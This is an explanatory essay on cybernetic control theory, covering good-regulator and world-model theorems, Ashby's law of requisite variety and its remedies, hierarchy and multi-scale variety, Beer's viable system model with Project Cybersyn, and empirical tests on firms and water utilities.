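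Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind required the controller to be competent at many goals instead of perfect. Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. The controller, which they call an agent, sees the whole state. For any goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its "world model" is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

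An outsider can extract these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can satisfy its instructions either by repairing a machine in a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer. Because the robot is competent, its choice is evidence of which option is more likely to succeed. Comparing many such pairs narrows down the probability of each step, with an error of at most

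√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models.

The paper also reports experiments in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. None of the trained agents met the theorem's condition, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

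The theorem doesn't extend to simple controllers. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only has to bring about the right state on the next step needs no world model, and that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices. They also note that the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, cover simple controllers by using weaker requirements. Their controller and environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps, and the controller may see only part of the environment. The controller counts as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states that it and the environment never leave once inside. They prove that an observer can then interpret each of the controller's internal states as a belief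 about the environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings come in.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and the room temperature goes at most a degree past either limit. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 19 and 22. After each reading, the belief assigned to the thermostat's new state is still true.

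Conversely, any consistent set of beliefs under which the goal is always satisfied corresponds to a set of states that the pair never leaves. But the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the controller, what its goal is and which set of states to use. The beliefs can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues' example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so one belief, that the door is somewhere acceptable. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. Because the theorem covers doorstops too, Virgo and colleagues reject the conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

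Ruffini measures regulation by program length. The world and the controller are both computer programs, which interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a record of outcomes. The record's complexity is the length of the shortest program that could print it. A controller is good if the record is simpler with the controller on than with it off, and Δ is the difference in bits. A controller contains a model if the world can be described in fewer bits once the controller's program is known, and M is the number of bits saved. Suppose an observer considers shorter programs more likely in advance. After seeing the simple record, the observer gives any particular pair of world and controller a probability of at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). This limit halves for every bit that M is below Δ.

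Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it very unlikely that a controller shares little information with the world. However, the limit applies to one pair of programs at a time, and a great many pairs might explain the same record. A controller can also have a large Δ without any model. Suppose a switch opens a chute that forces every box into the correct position. With the switch off, a record of 1,000 random positions takes about 2,000 bits. With it on, the record is 1,000 zeros, which a very short program can print, so Δ is nearly 2,000 bits. But a program that only keeps a switch on is too short to hold more than a few bits about the boxes. Someone who can inspect the controller should therefore do so rather than infer a model from Δ.

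In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Bradly Alicea and three colleagues defend a broader reading of Conant and Ashby. They treat good regulation as a continuing process in which a controller adjusts itself through feedback until its states match the system's one for one, and they suggest thinking about the compressed world models used in AI this way. They don't prove a theorem. A one-to-one match is a stronger condition than Conant and Ashby established, and many controllers don't need it. The paper is more useful for its examples of where the match fails, such as rare bursts and changing conditions.

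The table compares the theorems and uses the doorstop as a test case.

| Result | What the controller must do | What "model" means | Does a doorstop have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Minimise outcome entropy while seeing the state, without needless randomness | One response for each state | Yes, a constant one |
| Internal model principle | Remove all long-run error from a class of disturbances in a linear system | A working copy of what generates the disturbances | The principle doesn't apply |
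| Wentworth | Make the best later decisions from the smallest possible memory | Stored probabilities for the system's state | No, it has only one task |
| Richens and colleagues | Succeed nearly as often as possible at many long goals | Recoverable estimates of what each action leads to | No, it can't pursue many goals |
| Virgo and colleagues | Stay within a set of acceptable states | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to it | Yes, a trivial one |
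| Ruffini | Make the record of outcomes simpler than it would otherwise be | Information shared by the controller's program and the world's | Hardly, because its program is too short |

The more varied the tasks a controller performs successfully, the more we can infer about its knowledge. A controller with only one task may succeed because a fixed action happens to work, or because its surroundings guide it to the goal like a chute. None of these theorems guarantees that a controller's knowledge will be correct in situations that don't meet the theorem's conditions.

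### Why the model is incomplete

In *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge*, Heylighen (1993) argues that the model in any control system is necessarily incomplete, for several reasons. Quantum uncertainty limits what anyone can measure. Signals travel no faster than light, so information is always slightly out of date when it arrives. Decision-makers never have all the information they need to make the best choice. A system can't represent itself completely, so it can't fully know how its own actions will affect the disturbances it faces. Trial and error, which Heylighen regards as the source of all models, can't produce a complete picture of an infinitely complex environment. A model also has to be simpler than the thing it represents, or it would run no faster and couldn't anticipate anything.

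These reasons differ in strength. Quantum uncertainty makes no practical difference to a thermostat. The argument about speed has exceptions, since an exact copy of a computer program on a faster machine can predict what the original will do. The point about self-reference matters more in practice. A traffic service that recommends a quiet road to thousands of drivers fills that road, so its forecast is wrong unless it accounts for the drivers who follow the recommendation.

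An incomplete model can still allow perfect control. The machine on the conveyor belt needs information about how far each box has turned, but not about its weight, colour or contents. Gaps are dangerous when they affect the outcome. A controller usually can't detect these gaps itself, so people have to look for them by testing.

### Testing under interventions

Ordinary records can make a controller look better informed than it is. Suppose the vents of a greenhouse open every hot afternoon and close every cool night. In the log, the vents' position correlates strongly with the temperature, and the plants do well, but the vents may be on a timer. Someone can test this by heating the greenhouse at night. If the vents stay closed, the controller is using the time, not the temperature, and it will fail on the first hot evening.

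Two tests would expose the reversed thermostat. Opening a window on a cold day makes the room colder with the thermostat on than with it off. In any weather, an engineer can warm the thermometer by hand and see whether the heater starts. Ruffini's method also compares "on" with "off". The tester compresses the records from both conditions with the same software and compares their compressed lengths. As a check, he suggests adding a controller that acts at random. The method measures how orderly the outcomes are, so the tester still has to confirm that they are acceptable.

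If the tester has access to the controller's internal workings, they can intervene there too. Li and colleagues propose criteria for deciding whether a neural network contains a model of the current state of the world. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network takes in camera images and sends commands to the motors. The network contains a model of the room if a simple calculation can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity. It has learned the model only if an equally simple calculation can't read the position directly from the images. Researchers can then change the position encoded in the network and see whether the robot moves as if it were somewhere else. If it doesn't, the network contains the model but doesn't use it to control the robot.

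Examining how a controller works internally can reveal differences that don't show in its performance. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences without containing anything most people would call a model of the game. The table is adequate for tic-tac-toe because it can list every case, but a controller that relies on a list in a larger world will eventually meet a case that isn't on it.

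### Testing on rare disturbances

A controller can succeed for years with a wrong response to something that seldom happens. If a disturbance has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring each day, there is a 37% chance that a log of 1,000 days doesn't contain it. The bound that Richens and colleagues proved also allows an agent to be wrong about rare events. For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a transition with a probability of 0.001 can be off by as much as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent can do well at all its goals while treating the event as impossible.

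Alicea and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model of a sandpile, which stays quiet for long periods and then releases avalanches of very different sizes. A controller that learns mostly from the quiet periods models them well but fails when an avalanche comes. They compare this to an emergency stop on a bicycle, which a cyclist can't prepare for in a predictable way.

Staging rare disturbances is better than waiting for them, which is why pilots practise engine failures in simulators. The tester should go through every row of the outcome table, including rows that nobody has seen in operation, and record whether each response leads to an acceptable outcome. If the controller's response to a disturbance is partly random, a single success is weak evidence that it works reliably. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 successful trials in a row. Even then,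 the result applies to the real disturbance only as far as the staged version resembles it.

### Testing after the system has changed

A controller's knowledge can become wrong without any change in the controller. A helmsman learns to turn the wheel to starboard to swing the bow to starboard. When the ship moves backwards, the same turn swings the bow to port. The helmsman's rule and the mutual information between the ship's heading and the wheel are unchanged. But the outcome table has changed, so the rule now makes every error larger, as a reversed thermostat does.

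Conant and Ashby allowed for slow drift in the probabilities of the system's states. Their theorem then holds for each period in which the probabilities are nearly constant, and the best mapping changes from one period to the next. A controller with a fixed mapping therefore becomes outdated, even if that mapping was the best possible one at first.

A controller that achieves many goals in one environment may fail when that environment changes. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned which things cause which. Richens and colleagues compare this result with their own later theorem, which covers agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment. Those agents need less knowledge. For example, a boiler's pressure and its gauge reading rise and fall together, so a controller can do well without distinguishing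 them. If the gauge sticks, a controller that treats the reading as the thing to be controlled may keep adding heat while the pressure climbs.

Anyone who changes the equipment, the sensors or the conditions of use should therefore repeat the tests, including those the controller passed before, because learning a new mapping can damage an old one. Alicea and colleagues describe an agent that learns to move in a rotating force field and then has to learn again after someone turns it by 90 degrees. Relearning partly destroys the first mapping, and the agent recovers it only when it returns to a similar position and practises again.

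## What to do when options or knowledge fall short

Suppose the pumping station has eight equally likely faults, but the operator has only four actions. No two faults lead to the same result under the same action, and only full water pressure is acceptable. The faults have 3 bits of variety and the actions have 2, so the operator is 1 bit short, and at least four of the faults will leave the station without full pressure.

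The possible remedies change different parts of the formula H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D) − K:

| Remedy | Effect on the formula | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce or block disturbances | Lowers H(D) | A barrier may also keep out things people want, such as fresh air | The disturbance arrives by another route |
| Add buffering | Raises K | Space, weight or stock, and often slower corrections | A long or large disturbance exhausts it |
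| Widen the acceptable range | Raises the H(E) that people will tolerate | Somebody has to live with the worse outcomes | Some limits, such as a boiler's bursting pressure, can't move |
| Add responses | Raises the ceiling on I(R;D) | Equipment, and more to learn | The controller doesn't know when to use them |
| Improve sensing | Raises I(R;D) if the controller uses the readings | Instruments, and time to read them | The sensor detects a difference that doesn't affect the outcome |
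| Learn the mapping | Raises I(R;D), or corrects a wrong pairing, which the formula doesn't show | Mistakes made while learning | The system changes |
| Divide the work | Combines the I(R;D) of several controllers | Communication between them | They work against each other |

There are several ways to make up the station's missing bit of variety. An engineer can replace the parts that cause the four faults no one can correct. A storage tank can make the faults equivalent in pairs, so that one action corrects both faults in a pair. The town can accept reduced pressure as well as full pressure. Or the operator can be given four more actions. Each works only if it covers the faults that now lead to a bad outcome.

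These remedies also differ in how much the operator has to know. With fewer faults, a tank or a lower standard, 2 bits of information about the fault can be enough. With eight actions for eight faults, the operator needs all 3 bits. If the alarm panel supplies only 2, the operator will have enough actions but too little information to always choose the right one.

Buffering can hide faults. If the operator learns about them only from the pressure in the town's pipes, a tank that holds an hour's water delays detection by an hour, and the repair may not start until the tank is empty.

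Ashby included lowering the standard in his list, but called it "somewhat trivial". Choosing a lower standard still takes thought, because a standard for single events doesn't determine the standard for a whole year. In his examples, a person with three lottery tickets does well if one wins, but a defendant in three murder trials needs three acquittals. A town that tolerates an hour of low pressure may not tolerate one every day.

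### Ashby's advice for very large systems

The last two chapters of Ashby's 1956 book concern controllers that face systems much larger than themselves, such as an economist trying to prevent a slump. He argued that the variety of disturbances, more than size itself, overwhelms the controller. A larger system usually brings more disturbances because nobody knows exactly what state each part is in, and outside influences can enter through any part.

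If a controller's capacity is fixed, rearranging its parts can't raise the limit on how much it can control. Ashby advised getting close to that limit and choosing carefully what to control. An ecologist, for example, might control virus infections and leave bacterial ones alone.

When neither the capacity nor the standard can change, the only hope Ashby saw was that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. Suppose an electricity company supplies ten districts, and demand in each is either high or low. There appear to be 1,024 possible patterns, or 10 bits. But if cold weather raises demand everywhere at once, only two patterns occur, and one thermometer can show which to prepare for. This constraint removes 9 of the apparent 10 bits. Finding it corrects an overestimate of H(D) without changing H(D) itself. The company can rely on the constraint only while it lasts. If a factory in one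 district starts working at night, the thermometer won't show the extra demand.

Ashby paid most attention to one kind of constraint, repetition. Suppose draughts, sunshine and cold flasks disturb a water bath 400 times in a year. There are 3^400 possible sequences, or about 634 bits, so nobody could prepare a separate plan for each. A machine with three rules can handle them all, because each kind of disturbance needs the same response every time. An observatory preparing for a supernova can't save effort this way, since its director will probably see no more than one.

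### Building a controller that builds controllers

Because most disturbances repeat, people who want a steady outcome can build a machine to maintain it. In one of Ashby's examples, a water bath needs its temperature raised or lowered 100 times a day, which amounts to 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If selecting the parts and connections of a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, that selection leads to 36,500 bits of correct responses over the year, an amplification of about 36.

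A thermostat can do more regulating than its builder does without breaking the law of requisite variety, because it uses information that never passes through the builder. The builder decides how it should react to each temperature, and the thermometer measures the temperature. Similarly, a crane driver can lift a locomotive with a small movement of the hand because an engine supplies the power.

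The method can have more than two stages. Twenty people may be unable to adjust the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand but able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners. A doctor who keeps the twenty people healthy is then a controller at a third level. Ashby thought that mammals control themselves similarly. Their genes have too little capacity to specify a response to everything an animal will meet, so they specify a brain that can learn, and the animal learns the rest from its surroundings. He ended by asking whether people could build a controller with much more capacity than a human to deal with the ills of society.

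Amplification applies to mistakes too. If the thermostat's builder swaps two wires, that one wrong choice leads to 36,500 wrong responses a year.

Someone also has to find the right design. A machine with 50 inputs that can each take 25 values has about 10^70 possible settings, too many to test one at a time. Ashby showed that it is much faster to rule out half the possibilities at each step. He put the number of atoms in the visible universe at about 10^73. A searcher who halved the remaining atoms with one yes-or-no question per second would find any particular atom in just over four minutes.

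A designer can use a similar shortcut if the machine's parts don't affect one another. When each of the 50 inputs controls only its own part, the designer can test the inputs separately and needs at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 tests. Ashby called such machines "reducible" and thought that the chance of designing a large controller in a reasonable time depended heavily on this property.

### Learning the mapping by trial

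When nobody knows the right mapping, a controller can look for it by trial. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) explained this with the homeostat, a machine he built from four connected units. Whenever its magnets strayed too far from their central positions, switches kept changing the connections at random until the magnets stayed near the centre. In his 1956 book he suggested calling this "hunt and stick" rather than "trial and error", because the important thing is the success at the end.

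How long the search takes depends on whether the controller can keep partial successes. Suppose a controller has ten two-way switches and only one combination works. If it resets all ten at random and learns only whether the whole combination works, each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the search takes 1,024 tries on average, or about 512 if it never repeats a combination. If the controller can tell when a single switch is right and leave that switch alone, each switch takes two tries on average, so setting the ten one after another takes about 20. Searching for all ten settings at the same time takes fewer than five rounds on average.

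The difference comes from how much information the controller gets from each result. Learning whether one switch is right gives it 1 bit, and 10 bits are enough to pick one combination out of 1,024. A test of the whole combination nearly always fails, so its result gives only about 0.01 bits.

For N variables that each have a probability p of success per trial, Ashby calculated an average wait of 1/p^N trials if all must succeed at once, N/p if they succeed one after another, and roughly 1/p if they search independently. With 1,000 variables, a probability of one half and one trial per second, the first formula gives about 3 × 10^291 centuries and the second gives 33 minutes. (The book prints 8 minutes, apparently an arithmetic error.) He compared this with a crystal, which could never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place simultaneously, but grows easily when each molecule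 that happens to fit can stay.

A controller can keep partial successes only if its environment allows it to judge them separately. A learner driver who can only just steer may find that changing gear sends the car towards the pavement. Improving at one task can still spoil the other. Ashby therefore ranked environments with many closely linked variables as the hardest to adapt to.

Learning by trial also requires errors that the controller can detect and survive. Ashby described a girl of seven who could not feel pain. She had broken and dislocated bones without complaining, and her mother several times found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. She was able to move away but felt no pain to signal that she should. Traps and poisons also prevent this kind of learning, because the first mistake comes without warning and may be fatal.

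The timing of the trials matters too. A controller that changes its settings too quickly may abandon one that would have worked, but if it waits too long, it suffers the damage from a bad setting. Ashby had to make the homeostat wait two or three seconds between trials.

### When learned knowledge goes stale

When the homeostat adapted to a second environment, it usually lost its adaptation to the first and had to search for it again. Ashby saw this as an important difference from living things, since a child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two. He showed that dividing the machine into separate parts would preserve some of its learning, because a part that had found a good setting could keep it while the others kept searching.

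Even a controller with a perfect memory has to learn faster than the outcome table changes. Suppose the controller with ten switches makes one try per minute and keeps each correct setting, but the right positions change at random every hour, leaving each old setting as likely to be wrong as right. The controller takes about 20 minutes to find the combination and can use it for the other 40. If the positions change every 15 minutes, it will usually still be searching when they change again.

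If a system alternates between a few conditions, the controller can look for one mapping that works in all of them. Ashby's example is the way a snake moves, which suits both undergrowth and water. Such mappings become very hard to find as the number of conditions grows. Suppose a random mapping has a one in ten chance of suiting each condition, and a controller tries ten mappings per second. Finding one that suits three conditions takes 100 seconds on average, but finding one that suits twenty takes more than 300 billion years. Learning a separate mapping for each condition is usually better, provided the controller can tell which condition it is in.

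Some designers instead let the parts of a controller keep adjusting to one another while it operates. *Requisite variety, autopoiesis, and self-organization* reports that this kind of guided self-organization has solved changing problems more efficiently than traditional techniques. The controller must still learn faster than the problem changes.

### Adding levels of control

If one controller leaves too much variety in the outcome, another can deal with what remains. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* gives the example of a thermostat that holds a room at a set temperature. An infrared sensor at a higher level controls the thermostat's goal, raising the set temperature when people are in the room and lowering it when they leave.

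Aulin-Ahmavaara developed the law of requisite hierarchy from Ashby's idea of amplification. Under this law, controllers that are weaker, or less certain what to do, need more levels to achieve the same result. To see why using the entropy formula, suppose disturbances bring 6 bits of variety and each level works on whatever the previous one leaves. If every level uses four responses equally often and always picks the right one, it can remove 2 bits, so the controller needs at least three levels. If half of that choice is guesswork, so that H(R|D) is 1 bit, each level can remove only 1 bit and the controller needs at least six.

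However, each additional level can distort or delay signals. Suppose a report is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and each level reverses it by mistake 10% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information after one level, 0.20 after three, and only 0.05 after six. Orders can also be distorted on the way down. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Williamson represented this loss by the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If the fraction is 90% at each step, 73% of the original intention remains after three steps and 53% after six.

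Weak controllers therefore need the most levels of hierarchy and lose the most information through them. In a passage that Joslyn quotes, Aulin wrote that hierarchy can compensate for a lack of regulatory ability only "to a certain extent". Principia Cybernetica Web recommends making each level as capable as possible before adding another.

Aulin also applied the law to whole societies. As *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; the Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin* explains, he concluded that the more a society produces per person, the less hierarchy it needs. This conclusion also assumes that people in richer societies are better at regulating their own affairs. That may be true, but it needs evidence from history and economics, which the entropy formula can't provide.

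### Acting together at the right scale

Controllers can also share the work in parallel. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam show that such a group can have enough total variety and still fail, because its members don't act together when a disturbance is too large for any one of them.

For example, suppose the wind pushes a ship to port or to starboard, equally often, and only two tugs pulling in the opposite direction can hold it. One captain can see the wind and always pulls the right way. The other can't see it and pulls either way at random, so the tugs hold the ship only half the time. Yet they have enough options, with four combinations of pulls for two winds. Their combined response also contains full information about the wind, because the first tug's pull reveals it, so I(R;D) and H(D) are both 1 bit.

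Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's multi-scale law reveals this failure because it measures variety, which they call complexity, separately at each scale. For a system with two parts, x₁ and x₂, the complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of the pair, H(x₁,x₂). At scale 2 it is the mutual information between the parts, I(x₁;x₂), which measures how closely their behavior is coordinated. They measure the environment's complexity the same way, using the response it requires from each part. To match its environment, a system needs at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale.

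| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugs pulling independently | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Tugs pulling in step | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One ship that needs both tugs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two boats that drift independently, one for each tug | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The independent tugs have more complexity than the ship requires at scale 1, but none at scale 2. For two parts, the law holds because, if the system matches its environment, what the wind required of each tug can be determined from that tug's pull. Any dependence between the two requirements must then also appear between the two pulls, so I(x₁;x₂) can't be smaller than the mutual information between the requirements.

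A radio would solve the problem by letting the second captain copy the first. The captains could also coordinate without a radio if both could see the wind, since the law concerns only whether their actions are correlated, not how. But tugs that always pull in step can't look after two boats that drift independently. The complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the parts' separate entropies, which Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule. So as long as each tug keeps the same range of pulls and uses them equally often, the pair can gain complexity at scale 2 only by losing it at scale 1.

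The same trade-off appears in larger groups. In another of their examples, a leader has two subordinates, who each have two subordinates of their own. Each person's behaviour has a complexity of 3 bits. If everyone copies the leader exactly, the group has 3 bits at every scale from one to seven, or 21 bits in total. Giving the lower levels some freedom increases the complexity at small scales and reduces it at large ones, but the total is still 21. The figures for larger groups depend on how the analyst divides the group into parts. The law holds for every division that follows their method, as long as the analyst divides the environment in the same way. A shortfall under any such division therefore proves a mismatch.

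Small disturbances, such as raindrops hitting a surface, often need no response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014), which gives this example, criticizes Ashby's law for not distinguishing these from large disturbances that a system must respond to or perish. The criticism is fair for the simple form of the law, but the buffering term K already allows for disturbances that need no response. The multi-scale version adds the requirement that the response to a large disturbance also be large.

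As with the simple law, passing the test doesn't guarantee success. If both captains misread the wind and pull together in the wrong direction, they have exactly the complexity the ship requires at both scales, but they make it drift faster.

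## Applying the laws to organisations and public services

The managing director of a large firm can't respond personally to every broken machine, late delivery and angry customer. Stafford Beer, a British management scientist who knew Ashby's work well, built a theory of management on this limitation in *Brain of the Firm*, first published in 1972. He concluded that organisation "exists precisely to implement" Ashby's law. He thought that nobody can organise a large system down to the last detail, or should want to, and that good managers try to make regulation easier without imposing it.

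Beer's method was to filter what reaches managers, amplify what they can do, and leave local variety to local units. In a firm that runs three bakeries in three towns, for example, each bakery would handle the variety in its own town.

Suppose each bakery takes 20 readings a day, such as oven temperatures, flour in stock and loaves returned by shops. If every reading can take 100 equally likely values, independently of the others, the three bakeries together send head office about 399 bits a day. If they report only whether each reading is inside its normal range, and 2% of readings fall outside it, they send about 8.5 bits a day.

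The systems researcher de Raadt (1992), in *Cybernetic Filters and Management Information Systems*, expected such filters to stop managers from acting where no action is needed, spare them piles of computer printouts, and send each disturbance to the level that can best deal with it. But a filter can hide a problem. If a new flour makes every loaf slightly smaller in all three towns, each reading may stay inside its range, and head office will learn nothing until customers complain, so somebody still has to look at the raw figures from time to time.

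Amplifying can be as simple as letting each bakery manager spend up to £500 on emergency repairs without asking. Head office decides this once, and the managers can use it every week. A director can also control results without knowing how to achieve them. Ashby gave the example of the children's game "Hot or Cold?", in which a child who can see a hidden object guides a blindfolded one by saying whether he is getting warmer. A director who tells a bakery only that it is still wasting too much bread guides it in the same way, though the bakery may waste a lot more bread before it finds a method that works.

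The rest of the variety can be handled where it arises. Ashby noted that the parts of one cow interact much more closely than the cows in a herd do. Similarly, a bakery's ovens and staff affect one another every hour, while two bakeries in different towns seldom do, so it makes sense to manage each bakery as a unit.

### The viable system model

Beer's viable system model names five functions that he thought any organisation needs in order to survive. He numbered them Systems 1 to 5.

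| Function | In the bakery firm | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (System 1) | The three bakeries, each with its own manager | Nobody bakes |
| Coordination (System 2) | A shared timetable for the delivery vans | Two bakeries claim the same van |
| Day-to-day control (System 3) | An operations director who divides money and staff between bakeries and makes spot checks | One bakery pays overtime while another stands idle |
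| Looking outwards and ahead (System 4) | A small team that follows wheat prices, food law and rival products | The firm is efficient at making bread that nobody wants |
| Policy (System 5) | The board, which weighs present needs against future ones | The firm swings between cutting costs and chasing new ideas |

Suppose an oven fails at midnight, when the bread has to leave by 5 a.m. The bakery manager tries to repair it. If the repair fails, the operations director can ask another bakery to bake the missing loaves, and the coordinator changes the van timetable. The planning team may later notice that this type of oven keeps failing, and the board then decides whether to replace it or spend the money on something else.

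Beer wanted alarms to rise through the levels automatically if a unit didn't solve its problem within a set time. He called them "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, because they could also report unexpected successes. The time limit depends on how long the next remedy takes. If the second bakery needs three hours to bake and deliver the loaves, the alarm has to reach the operations director by 2 a.m., which gives the bakery manager two hours to fix the problem.

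The same model applies at every level. Each bakery also has to coordinate its shifts, control its costs, watch its local market and settle its priorities, and the whole firm may be one operating unit of a larger group.

Beer used ratios to compare unlike units. A bakery that makes 8,000 loaves a day but could make 10,000 with its present equipment has a productivity of 8,000/10,000, or 0.8. If it could make 16,000 once the firm removed its bottlenecks, its latency, the ratio of what it can do now to what it could become capable of, is 10,000/16,000, or 0.625. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.5. A fall in productivity is for the bakery manager to fix, but low latency calls for investment.

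The model is a useful checklist, but it doesn't follow from either law, since neither requires five functions. Achterbergh and Vriens, who compare Beer's work with that of the Dutch organisation theorist de Sitter, credit the model with defining the systems that are necessary and sufficient for an organisation to be viable. This claim needs evidence from organisations. They also note that the model doesn't seem to focus on how to design structures that support survival. In the bakery firm, it shows that somebody must coordinate the vans, but not whether to organise staff by town or by product.

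Beer also held that the varieties of managers, operations and environment tend to become equal, and that managers should arrange for this to happen with the least damage to people and the least cost. Dan Davies (2026), in *nice way and nasty way*, sketches a theory of history from this idea. When a system becomes more complicated, those who control it can become smarter, simplify the system, or try to control it in less detail. If they do none of these, he expects the varieties to balance anyway, in a nastier way.

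A clinic with too few doctors can hire staff or treat fewer conditions. If it does neither, the queue grows until some patients give up, which can bring demand back into balance with what the clinic can handle. However, Ashby's theorem doesn't predict that this balance will arrive. Under the theorem, a clinic could go on treating people badly for as long as its funders and patients put up with it.

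### Project Cybersyn

Beer had the chance to try his ideas on a national economy in 1971. Salvador Allende's government was taking much of Chile's industry into state ownership and asked him to help manage it. The project, Cybersyn, lasted until the armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973. It was years before Beer felt able to go through his Chilean papers and write a full account, which he added to the second edition of his book.

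Under the design, state-run factories sent daily figures on things such as output, raw materials and absent workers to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. A computer program compared each figure with its recent history and picked out changes that looked like more than chance. The factory's managers would hear first, and the next level up would hear only if they failed to solve the problem in time. The project also built an operations room with seven chairs and wall displays, but the room remained a prototype.

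In October 1972 lorry owners who opposed the government stopped work, and shopkeepers and many professionals joined them. Officials used the telex machines day and night to find out what was running short, which roads were open and where they could get lorries. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Gustavo Silva, an energy official, later said it had helped them bring in supplies using about 200 lorries while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

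This is reasonable evidence that a fast link between people who can see shortages and people who have lorries helps in a crisis. It is much weaker evidence for Beer's model. The messages that helped were written reports and requests about particular problems, not daily statistics filtered by a program. And the telex machines were useful only because the government still had some lorries to send.

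We also cannot tell how much the telex network contributed to the end of the strike. Allende brought military officers into his cabinet in early November, and the strike ended within days. There was no similar country without such a network to compare with Chile, and much of the testimony comes from people who worked for the project or the government.

The coup doesn't refute the model either, since a system for managing factories was never a defence against an army. But admirers who count the strike as a success for the theory should be able to explain why the coup doesn't count against it, using a rule they would have accepted beforehand. Whether the strike or the telex network counts as the disturbance also depends on whether one adopts the government's goal or the strikers'. Ashby mentioned systems in which several regulators pursue their own goals, but left them to game theory.

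### Testing the law on firms

Berrisford calls applications of Ashby's law to human institutions "more art than science". Researchers have tried several times to make them more exact. Lowe and Tinker (1976), in *The Architecture of Requisite Variety*, turned a model of management control into "observables" measurable with a range of instruments.

De Raadt (1988), in *Models, information, and systems viability*, tested hypotheses on data from insurance agents. He started from the claim that any system with a purpose, whether a missile, a predator or an organisation, needs a model containing enough information. How much is enough depends on how uncertain and complex the system's environment is and how much success the system needs to survive. An agent who must sell to one household in fifty can therefore manage with less information than one who must sell to one in five. This is a better starting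 point than counting options, because it treats information and the required level of success as separate quantities. De Raadt applied his hypotheses to groups, organisations and whole societies as well as individuals, but data on insurance agents bear most directly on people doing similar work, and a claim about societies would need its own test.

Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *Requisite Variety and Firm Performance*, criticise earlier tests for measuring variety without checking whether it was requisite, meaning whether the situation required it. Their own study examines how requisite variety affects risk detection, innovation and performance in 174 software firms that had gone public. The criticism is a good one, because a management team drawn from ten professions has more variety than a team of ten engineers, but this helps only if the firm faces problems that engineers can't solve. The sample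 limits what the study can show, though, because firms that go public have already survived the stage at which many others fail.

Counting variety also leaves out the law of requisite knowledge, which requires a controller to know which option to use. Suppose two housing offices deal with four equally common kinds of repair. One has four contractors, each able to do a different kind, and always sends the right one. The other has eight, two for each kind, but sends whoever is next on a rota, so it gets a quarter of the jobs right. The second office would score higher in a survey that counts contractors, and the survey couldn't show whether it needs more contractors or a better way of assigning them.

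A study of this kind can show whether firms are held back by a shortage of options or information, rather than by a lack of money or a product that nobody wants, but it cannot refute the theorem. If variety and success are linked, success may be the cause, since profitable firms can afford more specialists. A stronger test would give some units more options and others better information, then compare their results.

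### Ashby space and sixteen water utilities

Max Boisot and Bill McKelvey presented a diagram called Ashby space in a 2011 book chapter, and *Design for Dynamic Fitness* adapts it to city water supplies. The vertical axis shows how complex the environment is, and the horizontal axis shows how many different responses an organisation has. Greater complexity requires more responses, but a boundary marks the limit of the organisation's resources.

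An organisation that falls short can move to the right by adding responses, or downwards by finding a simpler pattern in what it faces. For example, a water company that has treated every dry month as a new emergency may discover that mountain snowfall predicts most of them. It can then ignore many daily changes in river flow and prepare for a few kinds of year. If the pattern is wrong, however, the company will wrongly believe that its conditions are simple. A company that keeps adding responses without looking for a pattern may run out of money. One that has cut its costs to the minimum for present conditions has nothing in reserve when conditions change.

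Moving right on the diagram adds options, while moving down requires knowledge, so the diagram separates two things that people often conflate when they use the word "variety". The study also accounts sensibly for buffering by counting the variability that reservoirs and other infrastructure let through, plus the work of managing that infrastructure, rather than all the variability in the weather. For instance, after a drought in 1991–92, Harrisburg's utility built a pumping station as an emergency source, which reduced what its managers had to cope with in later droughts.

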